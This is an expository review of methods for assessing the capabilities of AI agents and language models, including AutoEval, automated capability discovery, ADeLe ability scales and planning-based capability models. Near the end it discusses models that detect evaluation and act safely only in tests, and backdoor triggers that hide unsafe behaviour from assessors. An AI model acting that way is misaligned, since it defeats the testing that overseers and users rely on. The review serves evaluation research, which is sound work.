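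The layout also went wrong when it lacked a relevant feature. One artificial agent understood object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not record the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent lacked the ability altogether. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose design used only features in the layout. (For vision the error was larger in the smaller group, 0.24 against 0.16.)

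Burden and colleagues say the greatest obstacle is the detailed knowledge an expert needs to build the layout and a suitable set of tests. They expected the idea to extend to language, and researchers now use scales of task demands for language models. A layout for a household robot would need a list of the demands that household requests can involve, and each new kind of request might add to that list.

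### What each kind of result tells a user

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to carry plates to the table. She might receive any of these invented results:

| Result | Example | What she can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure case | The robot dropped a plate when low sun shone through the window | Draw the curtains or ask for a repair | How often this happens, and other causes of failure |
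| Success probability | It has an 80 per cent chance of carrying six plates across this kitchen | Decide whether to give it the job | Why it fails, and what state the kitchen is in afterwards |
| Capability model | With an empty gripper, it can move a plate from counter to table, with a 2 per cent risk of breaking it | Check the conditions and plan several steps | Anything her vocabulary does not describe, such as the sun |

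The failure case is the most certain of the three, since the owner can replay it in the simulator, but it is also the narrowest. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety because it covers only the scenes in the program and the property someone specified. Falsification therefore suits rules that hold for every task, such as a speed limit, better than goals that change daily.

An assessor can estimate the probability of success on an untested task if its demands are similar to those of tested tasks, which is useful when a robot's owner keeps asking for new things. But a robot that sets the table and floods the floor may count as successful, and the owner can't use the separate probabilities of success for two jobs to predict whether the first will leave the kitchen in a fit state for the second. She can predict this with a capability model, which is the main reason to accept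 the extra effort it requires.

An assessor could combine the two approaches. A search of the simulator might show that low sun causes the robot to drop plates, and "the sun is low" could then become a predicate in the capability model, which would otherwise have recorded the effect of sunlight as chance. This would still require someone to have included sunlight among the features to vary. Torfah and Srivastava, one from each research tradition, were among the four organisers of the January 2026 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl.

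## Test generation and ability scales for language models

An expert has to know which features of a task matter to build a runtime monitor or a measurement layout. General-purpose language models take on so many kinds of request that nobody could list the relevant features for all of them. Developers mostly rely instead on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that yield an average score. Questions from published benchmarks often end up in the training data of later models, and strong models soon answer nearly all of them correctly. An average score also gives users little idea whether the model can handle a particular request.

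Researchers have tried to replace fixed question sets by generating questions from a grammar or by having one language model invent tasks for another. Another approach keeps existing questions but rates them on scales that also apply to new questions.

### From a formula to English and back

*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoEval, also from Srivastava's laboratory. AutoEval tests whether a language model can translate a logical formula into English and back without changing its meaning. One program generates the formulas and another checks the results, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers.

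The formulas come from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a longer expression. In the grammar for propositional logic, the symbol S can become (S ∧ S), (S ∨ S), (¬S) or a simple statement such as p1. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Choosing rules at random might produce this sequence:

```
S
(S ∧ S)
(p1 ∧ S)
(p1 ∧ (S ∧ S))
(p1 ∧ (p2 ∧ p1))
```

AutoEval then tests the model on the last line as follows:

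1. It gives each statement a meaning. Here p1 is "it is raining today" and p2 is "it was sunny yesterday".
2. The model receives the formula and these meanings, and describes the formula in English. It might write that yesterday was sunny and today it is raining.
3. AutoEval clears the model's context, so that the model cannot look back at the formula. A script also checks that the description does not copy parts of it.
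4. The model turns its own description back into a formula, say p1 ∧ p2.
5. A theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The two formulas are equivalent, because repeating p1 adds nothing and the order makes no difference. A check that compared them as text would have marked the model wrong. Measures of word overlap can make the opposite mistake and give a wrong answer a high score. In an example from Karia and colleagues, adding "not" before "raining" reverses half the meaning of the English sentence, but the altered sentence still scores 0.74 out of 1 on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality.

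The ready-made datasets contain about 85,000 different expressions. Besides propositional logic, they cover first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", and regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Karia and colleagues tested 17 language models. On logic formulas with more than 20 operators, no model passed more than half the time, except on a dataset of very regular formulas used to calibrate the prompts. The models often misplaced brackets or got the order of operations wrong.

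These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The generator is still useful because it can produce longer formulas as models improve, and new formulas that no model has seen in training.

### How two errors can cancel

In one of the failed tests, the original formula was ¬p11 ∧ ¬p8, meaning that neither p11 nor p8 is true. The model described it as meaning that they are not both true, then correctly translated that description as ¬(p11 ∧ p8). The original formula holds in one of the four possible cases and the new one holds in three, so the prover rejected the pair.

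Suppose the model had also misread its description as "neither is true" when converting it back into a formula. It would have returned the original formula and passed, although its English was wrong. If the two statements were "the front door is locked" and "the back door is locked", someone relying on the description might believe that one of the doors was locked.

Karia and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. Let *p*_I be the probability that the model describes a formula correctly and *p*_A the probability that it translates a description correctly. Let *p*_H be the probability that, after both steps go wrong, the errors happen to restore the original meaning. The probability of a false pass is then:

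(1 − *p*_I)(1 − *p*_A) *p*_H

If the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and one double error in ten cancels out, the probability that a round trip contains two errors that cancel out is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Karia and colleagues add that repeating the round trip *n* times reduces this probability to its *n*th power.

The calculation is falsely reassuring if the model's errors are systematic. A model that always confuses "not both" with "neither" makes matching mistakes in both directions of translation. For formulas affected by this confusion, *p*_I and *p*_A would be 0 and *p*_H would be 1, and the model would pass however many times AutoEval repeated the test. Using a different model for the return translation would expose some of these confusions, but a failure might then be due to an error by the second model.

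### Predictive power

Translating formulas is a narrow skill, so Karia and colleagues also examine whether AutoEval scores indicate how models will do elsewhere. They define the predictive power of a benchmark A over a benchmark B as:

P_|A(B) = Pr(L₁ ≥_B L₂ | L₁ ≥_A L₂)

The predictive power of benchmark A for benchmark B is the probability that one model ranks at least as high as another on B, given that it does so on A. Suppose three models rank in the order X, Y, Z on A and X, Z, Y on B. Benchmark A puts X above Y, X above Z, and Y above Z. Only the first two of these orderings hold on B, so the predictive power is 2/3. Guessing the order of each pair at random would be right half the time on average.

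Karia and colleagues estimated this probability for several existing benchmarks, including FOLIO (logic questions written by experts) and HumanEval (programming problems). They found that AutoEval strongly predicted rankings on tasks involving formal languages, and did better than chance even at predicting measures of word overlap.

They also compared the scores directly. The correlation was at least 0.7 for FOLIO and most of the formal-language tasks, but between 0.5 and 0.7 for the first-order part of LogiEval, another reasoning benchmark. They attribute the weaker correlation to an imbalance in LogiEval, where 80 per cent of the questions have the same answer, so a model that nearly always answers "yes" does well.

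High predictive power would help someone choose between models, but it would not show that the chosen model can do the job. If two models score 90 and 40 on A, and 12 and 11 on B, then A predicts their order on B correctly, but both do poorly on B. Predictive power also depends on which models an assessor compares. The 17 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and very unequal models are easy to put in order.

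Training could also weaken the relationship. Karia and colleagues suggest using AutoEval's output to teach models to translate better. A model trained this way might rise in AutoEval's ranking without improving as much on anything else.

AutoEval needs no fixed question set or human marking, but it works only for languages in which a program can check whether two expressions are equivalent. No program can do this in every case for first-order logic, and 0.66 per cent of the checks timed out. AutoEval does not cover multi-step action, because the model only translates.

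Translation still matters for a taskable system, because methods such as QACE and PCML do not test how it turns a request into a formal goal. AutoEval comes closer, but the English in its tests is the model's own careful paraphrase of a formula. A high AutoEval score is therefore weak evidence that the model would correctly interpret an owner who says only "set the table".

### One model sets tasks for another

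Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, do without a formal language. In their method, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a language model they call the scientist invents tasks for a model they call the subject. The same model can play both parts. ACD repeats these steps:

1. Show the scientist a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
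2. Have the scientist write a new family of tasks as a Python program, with specific examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. The scientist also checks its program for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. Find the most similar tasks in the archive and have the scientist decide whether the new family is "interestingly new". If not, discard it.
4. Have the subject attempt the tasks several times. ACD records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

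When a task has a single correct answer, the program checks it. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, GPT-4o judges the answer.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents per task. Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but left "dog" in place when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat".

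This sharp contrast is useful to a developer, and a benchmark writer might not have thought to test either task. The scientist can also tailor its tasks to a weaker subject. In a separate run on Llama3-8B, it found 1,395 new tasks, including one in which the model repeated the same argument about a logic puzzle until it ran out of space.

Lu and colleagues checked the GPT-4o tasks with an online survey, in which participants judged 92.2 per cent of them clear and valid. If the tasks in the survey were typical, about 100 of the 1,330 were faulty. The participants also marked the subject's answers, and the automated marking agreed with theirs fairly well (F1 score 0.86). Where the two disagreed, the automated marking was more often too generous than too strict. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult.

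F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of passed answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that passed). It doesn't count wrong answers that the judge correctly failed, so a lenient judge can score high. If 75 per cent of the answers were right, a judge that passed everything would have an F1 score of 0.86. An assessor looking for failures would learn more from the share of wrong answers that the judge failed.

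### Blind spots that the models share

A human examiner who sets a bad question may notice the problem when reading the answers. This safeguard is weaker when one model writes the task, answers it and helps to mark it, because a gap in its understanding can affect every step.

This seems to happen in one of the examples that Lu and colleagues present as a surprising success. GPT-4o set itself the task of identifying a solid object from three views. The front view is 7 units tall, with a triangle 3 units high on top of a square with sides of 4 units. The side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top, but it is only 5 units tall, so no object fits both views if they are read literally.

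GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5 units. The answer contradicts itself, and a plain pyramid would look like a triangle from the side. Neither the scientist nor the subject pointed out the fault in the question, and the answer counted as evidence of good spatial reasoning.

A blind spot shared by the scientist and the subject can also keep a task from being proposed. When Lu and colleagues replaced the scientist with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they obtained 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many resembled the earlier ones, but others were of kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. This total is not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's, because each scientist model decided which of its own tasks counted as new. Still, GPT-4o had clearly missed many tasks that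 another model could propose.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models for this reason. That would help with blind spots specific to one model, but not with those they all share, which are likely when developers train their models on similar text. More varied tasks may also be harder to mark. For example, it is not obvious how to judge whether an invented language is good.

Running ACD for longer does not solve the problem either. After 5,000 rounds, about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, so many tasks probably remained to be found. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that ACD finds a stable "signature" of the subject. But every run used the same scientist model, so the similarity may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

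ACD's list of capabilities may therefore be incomplete, like iCaML's. It leaves out any capability the scientist does not propose, whereas iCaML's leaves out any the agent never shows in its recordings.

ACD removes the need for a person to list tasks or topics in advance, but it lacks the independent checker that makes AutoEval's marking reliable. It also does not cover multi-step action. Every task in the experiments was a written request with a single written reply, so a subject could be asked to describe how to set a table but not to set one. Lu and colleagues leave agents to future work. For a robot, the scientist would have to supply a simulated kitchen with each task, and a test that detects side effects such as a wet floor.

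### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every question on 18 scales to explain why a model fails and predict its answer to the next question. Generating more questions does not achieve this by itself. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

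Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, which covers everything from 5 upwards. A written rubric describes the levels and gives three sample questions for each. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that another person has moved might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer, so a multiple-choice question with four options would score 75 per cent.

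Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of these questions and then agreed on joint ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings across the scales. This automation is the main advance over the measurement layouts that Burden and colleagues made by hand.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions whose demand for natural science is at least as high as any other demand. They plot the success rate at each level and fit a falling curve. For Llama-3.1-405B, the curve crosses 50 per cent at level 4.3.

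The model's ability of 4.3, unlike its average score, does not depend on the mix of questions. The model answered 62 per cent of those science questions correctly. If a tester copied the level-5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the success rate at each level and the ability would stay the same.

The 18 abilities make up a system's profile, which can explain why it fails a question. In a simplified example by Zhou and colleagues with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

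Profiles of 15 language models, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, suggest that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Training a model to reason step by step improves its logic, its mathematics and its ability to identify relevant information.

The abilities are less separate than they appear in the profile. A level-4 science question may also demand level-4 logic, so a model that knows the science but reasons badly will get too low a science score. Several of the demands tend to rise together, especially those for abstraction, logic and critical thinking. When they do, a wrong answer gives little information about which ability was missing.

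### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues train a small program, called an assessor, on a model's past results to predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. The assessor receives only the 19 numbers for each question. They compare it with an assessor that uses word embeddings (numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

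The table shows each assessor's AUROC, which is the probability that it predicts a higher chance of success on a question the model answered correctly than on one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 19 demand numbers | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
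|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand numbers work as well as the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the small assessor took four seconds. The demand numbers have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Predictions based on embeddings are slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because they relied on wording peculiar to the old ones.

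On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the fine-tuned model.

With an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor wrongly ranks one in four pairs of a success and a failure, and this average covers large differences between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues explain that the benchmarks contain too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. The predictions were therefore least reliable for reasoning models, which developers have since concentrated on, and for unfamiliar questions, where users would most need them.

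The assessor uses the demand ratings directly, without the ability profile. Its success is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty, but weaker evidence that language models have 18 distinct abilities, particularly since Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted almost as well.

The method does not depend on one benchmark's mix of questions, and it can predict how a model will do on questions nobody has tried. It still needs a fixed set of questions, which every new model has to answer before anyone can predict its performance. The rubrics apply only to text and leave out robotics and most of navigation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the questions involve interaction or adapting to events, so the results do not cover multi-step action.

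### Ability scales in 2026

The collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. AlphaGalileo's press release, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, announced the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published version, mentions gains for GPT-5 as well as o1 and describes the method as extendable to robots and to systems that handle images.

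Microsoft also reports that the method predicts success with about 88 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. "Accuracy" may be a loose name for AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks in the 2025 version. If it does mean the share of correct predictions, the natural baseline is always predicting success, which would have been right about 71 per cent of the time for GPT-4o in the 2025 data.

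Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on them to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

Extending the scales to agents will require information beyond the written task description, as well as new rubrics. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether coding agents will succeed at tasks such as repairing a fault in a large program. Its predictions improved when they used the state of the existing code, the tests that the repair must pass, and a known solution in addition to the task description. The wording of an ordinary exam question, by contrast, often conveys its full difficulty.

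A household robot presents the same problem. "Put the plates away" is easy to understand, but the difficulty of the job depends on whether the cupboard is full, how high it is and what is in the way, so an assessor would have to rate the kitchen as well as the request. She would also lack some of the information that helped with the coding tasks, because users do not usually supply a worked solution or a test for success with a new request. When nobody has yet run any agent on a new benchmark, *Agent psychometrics* offers only a coarse first estimate of difficulty.

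## Which assumptions fail when users define the tasks

Unlike ratings of a written request, a capability model accounts for the kitchen where the agent works, but only under assumptions about the agent and the test environment. The table compares five planning-based methods with the assumptions that Srivastava and Verma list for the earliest of them.

| Method | Vocabulary matches the simulator's | Someone supplies a list of capabilities | Agent does not change | Outcomes never vary | Every relevant fact is visible |
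|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation algorithm | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| iCaML | Removed | Removed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| QACE | Partly removed | Needed | Needed | Removed | Needed |
| DAAISy | Needed | Needed | Partly removed | Needed | Needed |
| PCML | Removed | Removed | Needed | Removed | Needed |

iCaML and PCML accept a vocabulary coarser than the simulator's, but their guarantees still require it to be able to express what the agent does. With an incomplete vocabulary, QACE's description stays true but leaves things out. DAAISy allows the agent to have changed before the assessment, though not during it. No method in the table copes with hidden facts, and all five need a simulator.

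Suppose a household robot runs on a language model, can clean and carry things, and can order groceries online. Its owner tells it, "Get the flat ready for my parents' visit." Each assumption causes a different problem for an assessor trying to predict what will happen.

### A fixed vocabulary and an open request

The assessor might describe the flat with 20 facts, such as whether the spare bed is made, whether the hall is clear and whether there is milk in the fridge. The owner may also care that her father's walking frame fits past the sofa, and that the robot keeps the dried flowers her mother gave her. If no predicate covers them, the capability model cannot represent them, just as it could not represent the water in the jug.

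Programs can help people extend a vocabulary. Srivastava and Verma's tutorial suggests using TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for this, a method Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of cluttered rooms, and the program learns to recognise the concept from the activity inside a neural network. An assessor cannot see inside a black-box robot's network, but she could apply the method to a separate network that recognises images.

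Other programs learn the whole abstraction function. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* treats this as a separate problem and cites five papers on it, from 2018 to 2025. People supplied the predicates in the main experiments on all five methods in the table, so the results don't show how accurate a capability model would be if a program had learned the model's vocabulary. ATLAS uses a language model to invent the categories, but its experiment did not test whether they covered what a user cares about.

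Proposing a predicate is also easier than evaluating it. A language model could suggest "the flat smells fresh", but no function can compute whether that is true from a simulator that does not represent smells.

A longer vocabulary also requires more testing. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,048,576 states, and ten more raise the limit to over a billion. A vocabulary detailed enough for the owner's purposes could therefore leave most of PCML's pessimistic model blank.

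### Billions of possible goals

Even if 20 facts were enough, the owner could combine them into billions of goals. A goal can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, which gives 3²⁰ − 1 = 3,486,784,400 combinations, excluding the empty goal. Only 40 of these involve a single fact. Trying every combination once, at one test per second, would take about 110 years, although some are impossible, such as having the robot in two rooms at once.

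Short combinations of facts are more manageable, with 760 goals of two facts and 9,120 of three. At 25 runs per goal from a single starting state, the pairs would take 19,000 runs and the triples 228,000. Bramblett and colleagues tested only single facts. They suggest that future systems could learn from the user which goals matter, and this would shorten the list considerably.

The assessor can avoid testing most compound goals if she can predict them from simpler ones. Suppose the robot receives two intents in sequence, *c*₁ and then *c*₂. If the capability model is correct, the probability of ending in state *s″* is:

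P(*s″* | *s*, *c*₁ then *c*₂) = Σ_*s′* P(*s′* | *s*, *c*₁) × P(*s″* | *s′*, *c*₂)

The sum runs over every state *s′* in which the first job might end. For example, the robot might be asked to vacuum the living room and then make the spare bed. If it starts with a charged battery, it cleans the room and stays charged 60 per cent of the time, cleans the room but ends with a flat battery 30 per cent of the time, and fails to clean the room but stays charged 10 per cent of the time. It can make the bed 95 per cent of the time with a charged battery and never with a flat one. If making the bed does not dirty the living room, the chance of completing both jobs is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 per cent. Multiplying the separate success rates, 90 and 95 per cent, would give 85.5 per cent.

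The prediction is right only under certain conditions:

- The model covers bed-making in every state that the vacuuming can leave behind.
- The vocabulary includes everything the two jobs share. If the owner has one set of clean sheets, the robot can make her bed or the spare bed but not both. The model will show this only if it has a predicate for the sheets.
- The robot behaves the same way whether or not it has just done another job.
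- The robot receives the jobs one at a time.

The last condition matters because the owner gives one request and leaves the robot to divide it into jobs. A robot that knows about both jobs might recharge between them and do better than the formula predicts. It might also forget the second job or choose a bad order, such as mopping the hall before carrying muddy plant pots through it. The model could predict the effect of a given order, but not which order the robot will choose.

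Small errors can add up over a long series of steps. If the predicted distribution at each step is off by up to 2 percentage points in total variation distance, the prediction after ten steps can be off by as much as 20 points. Bramblett and colleagues scored PCML by comparing the model with the agent one transition at a time, so their score does not measure how often a prediction for a whole series was right.

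### What the simulator has to contain

PCML needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A simulated flat could do this for vacuuming, but ordering groceries is harder to simulate because it also involves the shop, the payment system and the delivery driver, which are outside the flat.

The assessor cannot test with the real shop, because the 25 runs of one query could place 25 orders, and resetting the flat would not undo them. She needs a copy of the shop that accepts orders without fulfilling them. She also has to make sure that the robot cannot reach the real shop during a test, for example through a saved password or a second app.

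Isolation makes realism harder. A mock shop that always has milk will never show what the robot does when the milk has sold out, which might be to substitute something the owner's father cannot eat. The assessor can program shortages into the mock shop, but only those she thinks of. The real shop also changes its website, prices and stock without telling her.

### Hidden facts, other people and memory

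The assumption of full observability fails when something relevant to the task is hidden. Suppose the robot can make the spare bed only if there are clean sheets in the closed wardrobe, and 70 per cent of the test flats had them there. If the vocabulary has no predicate for the sheets and each test allowed one attempt, the model gives the robot a 70 per cent chance of making the bed.

The 70 per cent success rate describes the test flats more than the robot. An owner who relied on it would also expect too much from repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 per cent. But a robot that fails because there are no sheets will fail every time, so the chance stays at 70 per cent.

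Other people can also affect the result of a task. A flatmate may cook while the robot is cleaning, or move the clean towels to another room. PCML treats whatever follows an intent as the agent's result, so a model learned from tests with the flatmate present would mix his habits with the robot's abilities, while one learned in an empty flat would leave him out. Either model's probabilities would be wrong for a home where the parents might arrive an hour early and want to help.

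The robot's memory may also be hidden from the assessor. If the owner mentioned last month that her mother is allergic to lilies, her robot may remove the lilies when it prepares the flat, while a fresh copy in the simulator leaves them there. Copying the memory into the simulator would solve part of this problem, but the assessor would need access to it, and the results would apply only to that robot at that time.

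### Updates that nobody announces

Srivastava and Verma's tutorial announcement describes these systems as learning continuously, so the assumption that the agent does not change conflicts with the systems' purpose. The company that runs the robot's language model might also replace the model overnight.

DAAISy can update a capability model after a change, but someone has to know when to run it. If the company does not announce its updates, the owner could schedule regular checks. She could test five of the 40 single-fact goals each night in a fixed rotation, and would then need at most eight days to find a capability that had stopped working completely. A partial decline would be much harder to notice, because detecting a small fall in a pass rate takes hundreds of runs.

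The checks would also come too late if the update happened the night before the visit. A provider could help by announcing each change and keeping the old version available until the user has tested the new one. This would not stop changes from the robot's own learning.

### Agents that may recognise a test

Every test result depends on the assumption that the agent behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. This is reasonable for a planning program that follows the same rules wherever it runs. A language model, however, works from a description or picture of its surroundings, and a test may look different from a real home. If the model can detect that it is in a test, its behaviour could depend on that as well as on the state of the home.

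A robot might recognise that a simulated flat is artificial and still clean it exactly as it would clean a real one, so recognising a test does not by itself make the results misleading. They become misleading if the robot is more careful because it is being tested, or if it takes risks because it treats the test as a game.

Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, says that models can detect whether they are being evaluated, and may act safely in tests and harmfully afterwards. To support the claim about detection, he cites a 2022 paper on evaluations written by language models and a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both are old sources for a claim about 2026 systems. His other examples include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model. These examples show that a model can behave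 differently under a particular condition, but not that ordinary training produces models that misbehave only outside tests.

The PCML experiments could not have revealed such a difference. Bramblett and colleagues collected the data for their final comparison in the same simulators used to learn the models, so a robot that behaved differently at home would have received the same score. An assessor could check for one by recording what the robot does in ordinary use and comparing how often each outcome occurs with the model's prediction. This would reveal common differences fairly quickly but could miss rare ones for a long time.

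### A theorem about conditions that tests rarely include

Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University (not Siddharth Srivastava, whose laboratory developed the methods in the table) proves several limits on what an assessor can learn from a black box. His paper's main result compares two models that behave identically except under some condition, which he calls a trigger. A trigger can be an ordinary condition. One of his examples is snow, which may be rare in a self-driving car's tests but common where its owner lives.

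Let ε be the probability of the trigger in a test, and δ its probability in real use. *L* is the difference in average loss with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessor who draws *m* independent tests at random, and knows nothing else about real use, has an expected error for at least one of the two models of at least:

(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose one robot always prepares the flat correctly, while another fails only when visitors are present, and then always. Visitors appear in 1 in 1,000 tests but in half of real requests, so the true failure rates in use are 0 and 50 per cent. After 100 random tests, the bound is 0.5/4 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.11. Whatever formula the assessor uses, her estimate for at least one of the robots will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average, because there is about a 90 per cent chance that no test includes visitors and the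 two robots give identical results.

The proof uses a standard statistical argument, and its conclusion is sound for random tests. But the planning methods choose their tests. For an assessor who can choose each test in light of the earlier results, Srivastava proves a different bound:

(ε*L* / 4) × (1 − *m*ε)

With the same numbers, this bound is roughly 0.02 percentage points, about 500 times smaller. It is small because the proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. An assessor then has no information about where to look, but users rarely encounter a trigger either. According to the paper, this construction cannot make triggers both rare in tests and common in use.

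For the planning methods, the effect of the visitors depends on the vocabulary and the simulator. If "visitors are present" is a predicate and the simulator can add visitors, the assessor can put them in the flat and see the second robot fail. If neither includes visitors, no available test can separate the two robots, however many tests the assessor runs or how they are chosen. Any estimate will then be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of the robots, which is half the difference between their failure rates.

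The paper's third result relies on cryptography. If a model's deployment environment contains a secret that activates unsafe behaviour, an assessor without the secret and with limited computing power has almost no chance of distinguishing the model from a safe one. This result rests on standard but unproven assumptions, and it applies only if someone built the model that way. It matters to a user who suspects the manufacturer of deliberate concealment, but it does not apply to a robot that is merely clumsy around guests.

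Srivastava recommends looking inside the model to get past these limits, and gives a number of samples that would be enough. His comparison is uneven because only the assessor who looks inside the model gets samples from real use. Even with a perfect probe of the model's internals, his formula requires about 39,500 samples of real use, and as many from the tests, to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who could run the robot on 738 random samples of real use and average the losses would achieve the same accuracy without looking inside. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the samples of real use. Srivastava notes that using simulated flats instead can bias the estimate by up to τ*L*, where τ is the total variation distance between the simulated and real flats, but nobody knows τ for a flat that the assessor has never seen.

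The paper also contains mistakes. One extension, to models whose unsafe behaviour is only partly distinguishable, by a degree *c*, is supposed to match the bound for chosen tests when *c* is 1, but the formula gives zero. This error does not affect the bound for random tests. Srivastava says his proofs concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions.

### When finite tests can certify a capability

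In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a family of tasks. They give a favourable answer for average performance in several environments. Suppose a manufacturer wants to estimate its robot's failure rate in each of 100 flats to within 5 percentage points. If the flats have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to the number of flats. For 95 per cent confidence in all the estimates together, simple random testing would take about 1,660 trials in each flat, or 166,000 in total.

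If the flats present similar situations, the manufacturer can test one common set and reweight the results for each flat. The number of tests needed is then at most proportional to (1 + *V*) times the logarithm of the number of flats, where *V* measures how badly the best common set fits the flat it fits worst. *V* is 0 if every flat presents the same mix of situations, and 99 if 100 flats have nothing in common. A robot manufacturer whose customers live in similar flats could therefore learn a lot from a moderate number of tests.

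Assessment is harder if the robot has to succeed in every case, because a model may make all its mistakes in a small set of cases that the tests miss. Wu and colleagues show that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, no assessor can reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with *M* errors among 2*ⁿ* tasks unless the number of tests grows at least in proportion to 2*ⁿ*/*M*. For instance, suppose a robot fails in 100 of the 1,048,576 states that 20 facts allow, and the failures could be anywhere. It would take about 31,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

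Wu and colleagues' solution is to assume some structure that links the model to the tasks. The interrogation algorithm does this by assuming that a short list of conditions governs each action. That is why it could learn the Freecell agent with 535 queries, although Freecell has far more states. PCML drops this assumption to accommodate language-model agents, and it is unclear what structure an assessor could safely assume for them instead.

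Wu and colleagues also assume for both results that the assessor knows the full family of tasks, and they leave other cases to future work. When an owner asks for her flat to be made ready, nobody has written down that family, and she may not know what she wants until she sees the result.

### What the methods can still offer

Researchers who developed the planning methods have a good reply to some of these objections. Verma and colleagues point out that sets of instructions and simulators often exist already. In *User Driven Assessment of Adaptive Taskable AI Systems*, Verma adds that the assessor needs only rudimentary answers to queries, which a simulator can supply. He limits this claim to fully observable settings in a summary of his dissertation.

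This reply is stronger for the robot's movements than for the rest of the request. A manufacturer probably has a simulator in which the robot vacuums and carries things, because its engineers needed one. They had less reason to simulate the owner's parents, her flatmate or the shop. An existing simulator reduces the cost of an assessment, but the assessor would still have to add whatever it leaves out.

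Verma and colleagues also defend starting with restricted settings. When they wrote the iCaML paper, they knew of no solution even for deterministic, fully observable agents, and they offered theirs as a foundation for the general problem. PCML supports this defence, since it could handle uncertain outcomes and language-model agents four years later. But every version still assumes full observability, which may be the hardest assumption to remove because an assessor who cannot see a fact cannot record whether the agent changed it.

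The owner can still get useful warnings from a partial model. If the tests showed that vacuuming often leaves the battery flat, she can ask the robot to make the bed first, even though the model contains nothing about her parents. But a side effect missing from the model may still happen.

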